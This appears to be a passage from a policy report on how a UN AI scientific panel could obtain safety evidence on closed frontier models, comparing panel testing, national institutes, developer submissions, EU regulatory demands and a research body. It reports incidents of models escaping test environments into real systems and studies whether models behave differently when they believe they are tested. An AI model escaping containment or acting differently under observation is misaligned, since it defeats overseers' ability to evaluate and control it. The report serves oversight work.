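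A company might also prefer one international assessor to dozens of national ones. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not go through separate procedures in every country. But the UN Panel cannot approve a model or excuse a company from a national test, so for now it would only add another assessor. The signatories of the open letter also want each company to admit several evaluators, so that readers can see where the evaluators disagree.

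Good results would help a company argue against harsher rules, and this could in theory put pressure on its competitors. Suppose four developers know that their models fail a safety test 1%, 3%, 5% and 11% of the time, and the public knows only the average, 5%. The two best gain by opening their files. The public then assumes that the other two average 8%, so the third gains by opening its files as well, and only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Unravelling doesn't start if opening the files does a company too much harm. If the harm is as great as that of appearing five percentage points worse, even the best developer stays silent, because opening its files would make it appear only four points better.

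Disclosure has drawbacks, though not all of them are large. A company with thousands of staff can spare the time for a study like METR's, even if checking a draft for secrets takes up senior employees' time. Leaks and lost secrets matter more, as Anthropic's redactions suggest, and a leak through an international panel could help Chinese rivals as well as American ones.

At least one developer seems willing to tolerate bad findings. Anthropic invited METR into its offices after METR had criticised its February risk report. A UN finding would be harder to ignore, though, because governments would quote it for a year or more.

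Liability may worry company lawyers most. Once an assessor has warned a company in writing about a fault, the company can no longer claim ignorance, and people harmed by the fault may use the warning in court. Foreign governments are interested in such liability claims. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, someone asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and she said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

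Developers will weigh these considerations differently. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. An international body that confirmed the danger would be of some use to a company that wants everyone to slow down, but could only hurt one that wants to go faster.

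### The American government

The United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, and it objects to global governance of AI more broadly. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the US delegation to the February 2026 summit promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

The US government wants to examine frontier models, but through its own institutions and on terms that companies accept. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that provides for government reviews of advanced models before release. A draft allowed 90 days for each review, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, and the final order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Officials finished the detailed framework for these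 voluntary reviews by 1 August, but would not comment on whether they would publish it (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If officials are reluctant to publish their testing rules, they will probably not volunteer the results to the UN.

The White House Accord, which Trump and a group of AI companies signed in September, follows the same approach. At its launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some dates.

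Each of the six has pledged to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

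The auditors could still be useful to an assessment body. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders oppose a slowdown, have agreed to hire them too. If all six companies published their auditors' reports, the UN Panel could cite the reports without asking for access. But a company negotiates its auditor's contract and can keep the report private unless the contract or the government requires disclosure. The Panel would also learn little about what a company's models can do from an audit of whether the company follows its own procedures.

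American companies can make at least some international commitments that their government does not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a declaration in Paris in November that the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Companies might likewise be able to share written test results with the UN Panel. Early access to a model like Mythos is less certain, since the government showed in June that it could make Anthropic cut off foreigners within days.

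Access could cause problems for the Panel even if the US government approved it. Oweke, in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that scientific panels lose authority when scientific credibility and political legitimacy fall out of balance. The Panel would run that risk if its evidence came only from American companies, on conditions set by their government.

### China

China voted for the UN Panel's members and generally favours the UN as the place to discuss AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to opening its companies' files. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration.

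American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks have continued under Trump, but they don't seem to have produced any promise to let an international panel examine either country's models. Bengio told Nolan that any meaningful response to models like Mythos needs an agreement with China, whose best models he estimated were about six months behind America's.

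Each government could reasonably fear giving away more than it gets. Chinese developers already publish many of their weights, while American companies guard their weights more closely than anything else, so the American government would see an exchange of weights as lopsided. Exchanging internal test reports would be fairer, because developers in both countries keep them private. Given Bengio's estimate of six months, a panel could also make its requests less alarming by asking about models six months after their release. Chinese competitors might by then have something similar, so the answers would reveal less to them, but the panel would also learn less about the frontier.

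### What earlier promises delivered

At Bletchley in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute early access. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the May 2026 agreements added three more companies on the American side. The promise therefore led to some early access, but this took up to two and a half years and required separate agreements with individual governments.

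In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. The Safety Report's 2026 edition counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, so companies kept this promise fairly well. They were less reliable about publishing safety documentation for individual models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document in August.

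The Seoul text was also vague about outside testing. Companies would consider evaluations by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments thought appropriate. For an American developer, the US government would therefore decide whether a UN body qualifies.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a similar loophole. Developers commit to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let a UN panel test its models can keep refusing and still be consistent with its existing practices. The declaration names neither assessment body. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

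The declaration could still help both bodies, because its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold stress-test results and risk assessments. The repository would be similar to the archive that climate modellers share, but the declaration gives no date for it and does not bind Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

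Companies kept the promise to publish a specific document by a set date more reliably than the promise to give outsiders access. If a panel wants a pledge that companies will still keep when they launch their next product, it should ask for named documents about named models, with a deadline well before its report is due.

### What could change a refusal

Governments' strongest means of getting developers to agree is probably to set conditions on selling in their markets. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, and Mottley wants models to be sold only if buyers have the right to cut them off. Barbados alone could hardly make OpenAI change its terms, but the European Union could, and it already has legal powers over general-purpose AI. A market condition would help the UN Panel only if it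 named the Panel or required companies to publish what the Panel needs. Under the current principles, a company could comply by using evaluators it chose itself.

Governments outside the two AI powers have shown some interest in stronger terms. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September. It asks companies to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks" and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signatories include Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. If these governments wrote access into their purchasing contracts, developers would have a commercial reason to agree, even without a new treaty.

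A serious accident could change minds faster. The leaders' call cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. If a model caused large losses in a country whose regulators had never been able to examine it, refusing access would be much harder to defend. But Washington might instead respond to the accident by restricting foreign access further, as it did in June because of the dispute over Fable 5.

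Whether a developer refuses may also depend on what the panel asks for. A developer has good reasons to deny forty people access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but far fewer to withhold the full test report on a model it has sold for six months, especially after a competitor has provided the same kind of report. A public log of requests would at least show customers and governments which companies had refused.

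At the Barbados summit, António Guterres urged governments to start work on a common framework for managing AI risks, including independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted it in place by next year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Governments could use talks on the framework to name the UN Panel as a recipient of test results, but the United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the companies concerned, could object.

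## Ways for evidence from closed models to reach an assessment

An assessment body can learn from tests of a model without holding the model. Evidence about a closed model could reach the UN Panel or the Safety Report in at least five ways, which differ mainly in who tests the model and how much the public sees.

| Route | Who asks | Who tests | Who sees the raw results | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
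| The panel tests the model | The panel | Its members or staff | The testers, and usually the developer | The panel's findings |
| National institutes test it | The panel | One or more institutes | The institutes, and usually the developer | The institutes' reports |
| Developers submit results | The panel | The developer | The developer and the panel | Whatever the panel cites |
| A regulator demands answers | The regulator, for its own scientific panel | The developer, or experts the regulator appoints | The regulator and some of its panel | What the regulator decides to release |
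| A research body studies it | The body's researchers | The same researchers | The researchers, and usually the developer | Scientific papers |

One question shows how much these differences matter: how often does an unreleased model behave differently when it believes that someone is testing it?

### What it takes to answer the question

Published figures show how often some models suspect a test, but give little information about how much the suspicion changes their behavior. Comparing the transcripts in which a model suspected a test with the rest wouldn't isolate that effect, because scenarios that look artificial may also differ in how strongly they tempt the model. A tester has to keep the scenario the same and change only the model's belief that it is being tested. One way is to add or remove details that make the task look like a real customer's. A tester with white-box access could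 instead suppress the internal signal that goes with the belief.

Models also vary from run to run. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs whatever it believes, two runs of the same scenario will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The tester therefore has to run each version of a scenario many times and compare the rates of misbehavior. An overall average can still hide changes that cancel out. If the belief makes the model behave better in six of 100 scenarios and worse in four, its behavior has changed in ten, but the net improvement is only two.

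Detecting a small difference between two versions takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² independent runs of each version. For rates of 2% and 4%, that is about 1,140 runs per version.

A hypothetical study might use 200 scenarios, with two versions of each and 20 runs of each version, for 8,000 runs in all. That leaves some margin, since a tester learns less from 20 runs of one scenario than from single runs of 20 scenarios. At $5 a run, the computing would cost $40,000. Three people working for 12 weeks at $5,000 a week each would cost $180,000, for a total of $220,000. These prices are invented, and long tasks for AI agents could cost much more.

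### The panel tests the model itself

The UN Panel would write the scenarios, ask the developer for a version of the model that won't change during the study, and run the scenarios on it. A small team would see the transcripts, and the rates would appear in the annual report. The Panel would control the definitions and could put the same scenarios to several companies' models.

The Panel probably couldn't finish the illustrative study in time, because it takes 36 person-weeks. Five members who each gave half a day a week would need 72 weeks, and by then the developer would probably have released the model and perhaps replaced it. Hired staff could do the work in 12 weeks, but the Panel would first have to find donors, recruit people and negotiate with the developer.

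The Panel would also be assessing its own experiment. An assessor would find it harder to say that a study used a poor definition of misbehaviour if a colleague had run it. The Panel could publish half of its scenarios and keep the rest for the following year, so that outsiders could check the work but developers couldn't train on every scenario.

### National institutes test it and publish

Some national institutes already have the staff and access that the Panel lacks. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according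 to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, India and all of Latin America are outside the network.

The network has published three joint tests. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public sets of questions, and their experts met weekly to compare methods (Singapore AISI). The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The United States is not on the published participant lists for the second and third tests, although its institute has agreements with more developers than any other institute is known to have.

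None of these exercises was meant to rank models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the agent tests, has 158 tasks in its fraud and leakage part and calls the two models tested there Model A and Model B. It describes A as large and closed, and B as smaller and open-weight. That is enough for a study of methods, but outsiders couldn't repeat the test on the same closed model, and the UN Panel couldn't use the result to draw conclusions about a particular developer.

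An institute can take part in a joint test without running it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed each institute's documented role and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, and Singapore ran them. The published records show neither Kenya nor Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Because Canada is a wealthy country, a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, and Canada may have preferred other work. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya was the only country with many speakers of any of these languages that had an institute in the network.

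If one of the ten institutes runs the model and the other nine comment on its output, a mistake in the set-up affects them all, so the UN Panel has less reason to count them as ten independent checks. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and be free to publish separately. The Panel could ask for at least two institutes to have both.

The Panel's co-chairs could ask the network's coordinator which members have access to a suitable model for the question about models' belief that they are being tested. UK AISI has already published how often one unreleased model considered that it might be in a test, so part of the work is done, but the network has no agreed method for the rest. Its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to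 behave in a certain way. Two institutes could therefore report different rates because they defined misbehaviour differently.

Members have begun to discuss how much evaluators should disclose. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal to be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold hazardous data and ways of defeating safeguards. That would suit this question well, since most of the scenarios needn't involve weapons. A government could still stop its institute from publishing an embarrassing result, or a developer could end the institute's access, and the Panel could do nothing about either.

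### Developers submit their own results

A developer that studies whether its models can tell when they are being tested may already have results the Panel could use. The Panel could send every company the same request for such results and promise to cite only what the company agrees to make public. Two or three people working for the Panel would read the full reports of the company's own tests.

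Some companies willing to meet that condition would publish the results without being asked. A request still makes the figures easier to compare, and it may bring in tests that nobody at the company thought worth writing up.

The condition has to cover the whole test report, not only the sentence the Panel cites. Suppose a company tried five versions of the experiment and found that the belief changed the model's behaviour in 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 9% of scenarios. If the Panel cited 2% and only that figure became public, readers wouldn't know about the 9%. Where transcripts are hazardous, the "tiered disclosure" that Jackson and colleagues call for could help. Everyone would see the method and totals, but only qualified testers would see the dangerous details. The Panel shouldn't cite a finding that depends on those details alone.

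Companies could still send only the tests that went well. Advance notice of planned tests, which EFSA requires for pesticide studies, would make this harder. The developer of an unreleased model may also not want rivals to know how far along it is, so it might agree to publication only on the release date.

Reading the files would take the Panel perhaps four person-weeks, or $20,000 at the illustrative rate. Outsiders could check the arithmetic and criticise the scenarios, but they couldn't confirm that the model behaved as the company says.

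### A regulator asks for a scientific panel

Unlike the UN Panel, the European Union's scientific panel on AI works with a regulator that can require AI companies to answer questions. The panel exists under Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel's jobs include warning of risks, helping to develop tests and advising on which models count as posing "systemic risk".

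The European Commission appointed 60 experts for two-year terms in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Every EU country has at least one expert and none has more than three. At least 80% come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The members sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which the UN Panel doesn't do. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

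The panel itself can't order a company to do anything. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to use its investigative powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to make such a demand if it gives good reasons and the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. Each demand sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

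Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if documents aren't enough or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the EU panel, and require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. In principle, a panel member could therefore test a closed model over the developer's objections.

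The AI Office has held its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September. On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves AI. Within days, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

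Panel members contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which is close to the question of whether models believe they are being tested. The public account doesn't show which questions came from the panel, or whether the panel used its right under Article 91 to request information for its own work.

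OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the European Commission, but their answers are not public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The regulator got replies from two leading developers in roughly two months, which is faster than almost any voluntary arrangement, but those replies are so far of no use to the UN Panel.

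The law is also weakest for models that aren't on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a release, and both summer incidents happened during testing. Lawyers dispute whether the rules cover the incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc describes a possible way round the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission could probably get the test-belief results for a model once it was on sale in the EU, but not months before.

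Even when a company is legally required to provide information, assessors still get only the company's own account. The threat of a fine makes an outright lie less likely but does little about a badly designed test. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Article 92 gives the AI Office the legal means to do so, but the Office doesn't appear to have used it yet.

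The UN can't simply copy this arrangement. The AI Act applies directly to companies selling models in the EU, but most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations to states. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A treaty could require states to make their companies answer, as the chemical weapons ban does, but it would bind only the states that joined.

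The EU can't easily pass what it learns about closed models to the UN Panel, because Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects companies' confidential information. The Commission can share such information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable agreements, but the UN Panel isn't a regulator. The Commission could help most by publishing a version of the information without the trade secrets, which the Panel could cite like any other document.

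### A research body with its own access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager, Bengio and others, makes a more ambitious proposal, describing four possible institutions. One is a commission to build scientific consensus on advanced AI, which resembles the UN Panel. Another is an AI Safety Project, a large research collaboration modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would get access to models through agreements with developers.

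They intended the Project mainly to find ways of making AI safer, but it could also supply an assessment body with evidence. Its researchers would choose the questions, run the tests and publish papers. The UN Panel would read those papers as the IPCC's authors read climate research, so different people would run and judge each study. A permanent staff could also put the same scenarios to successive models from several companies, which would show whether the effect of models believing they are being tested was growing.

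Ho and colleagues saw two main difficulties. The Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention, and developers might refuse to share models for security or commercial reasons. A body with many member states would also face the same export rules and vetting problems as the UN Panel.

Setting up an international AI laboratory would be slow. CERN's founding convention took effect in 1954, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and don't expect research operations until 2034. An AI laboratory could rent its computers, so three years seems possible if governments agree quickly. A staff of 100 at the illustrative rate would cost $26 million a year, excluding computing costs. That would be far too much to spend on one question, but more reasonable for a programme of several dozen.

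### Comparing the five on one question

The times and costs below are illustrative, except for the two months for replies, which comes from the EU's experience this autumn. They are based on the invented study of 8,000 runs and assume that the developer cooperates where its consent is needed.

| Route | Time to an answer | Cost | Consent needed | What an outside reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
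| The panel tests the model | 72 weeks part-time, or about 9 months with hired staff | $220,000 | Developer, and possibly its government | The scenarios and scoring the panel publishes |
| National institutes | About 5 months | $220,000 for each institute | Developer and the institutes' governments | The same, plus a second institute's figures |
| Developers' submissions | 2 to 3 months | $20,000 for the panel | Developer | The full test report, but not the model |
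| EU regulator | About 2 months for replies; publication uncertain | $20,000 to read the replies | None for models on the EU market; disputed before release | So far, nothing |
| Research body | About 3 years, then 5 months | $26 million a year | Governments and developers | Papers, methods and perhaps code |

The two quickest ways to get an answer rely on the company's own tests, while independent testing takes longer and costs more. An institute could narrow this gap by repeating a sample of a developer's tests. This would fit the French institute's advice that evaluators with limited resources start with light testing and go deeper only if they find something.

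Suppose an institute reran 20 of the 200 scenarios, running each version 20 times. The 800 runs would cost $4,000, and the work would take perhaps three person-weeks, costing another $15,000. If the company's records implied eight failures in the 400 runs where the model thought the task was real, and the institute counted 24, one of the two sets of results would clearly be wrong. A count of 12 could easily be chance. The sample would catch a badly misleading report but not a slightly flattering one. Reading the company's files and running the check would cost $39,000 in total.

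### What the UN Panel could do under its present mandate

Under resolution 79/325 as it stands, the Panel can ask national institutes a question and cite what they publish. The institutes would decide whether to run tests to answer it, so the Panel wouldn't be commissioning research.

The Panel can also read developers' submissions, once it has rules for handling them, and cite anything the European Commission releases. The Panel could start on all of these before its May 2027 report, but a new institute study would have to begin almost immediately to be ready in time.

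The Panel would probably need a new decision by the General Assembly to test an unreleased model itself, whereas the Safety Report's organisers could decide on their own to run tests. Without a treaty or national legislation, neither body could compel a company to answer questions.

A research body would also need its own founding agreement and budget, but it would not have to be set up under the UN. A few governments could start one with willing developers, and the Panel could cite the body's first paper without changing its own mandate.
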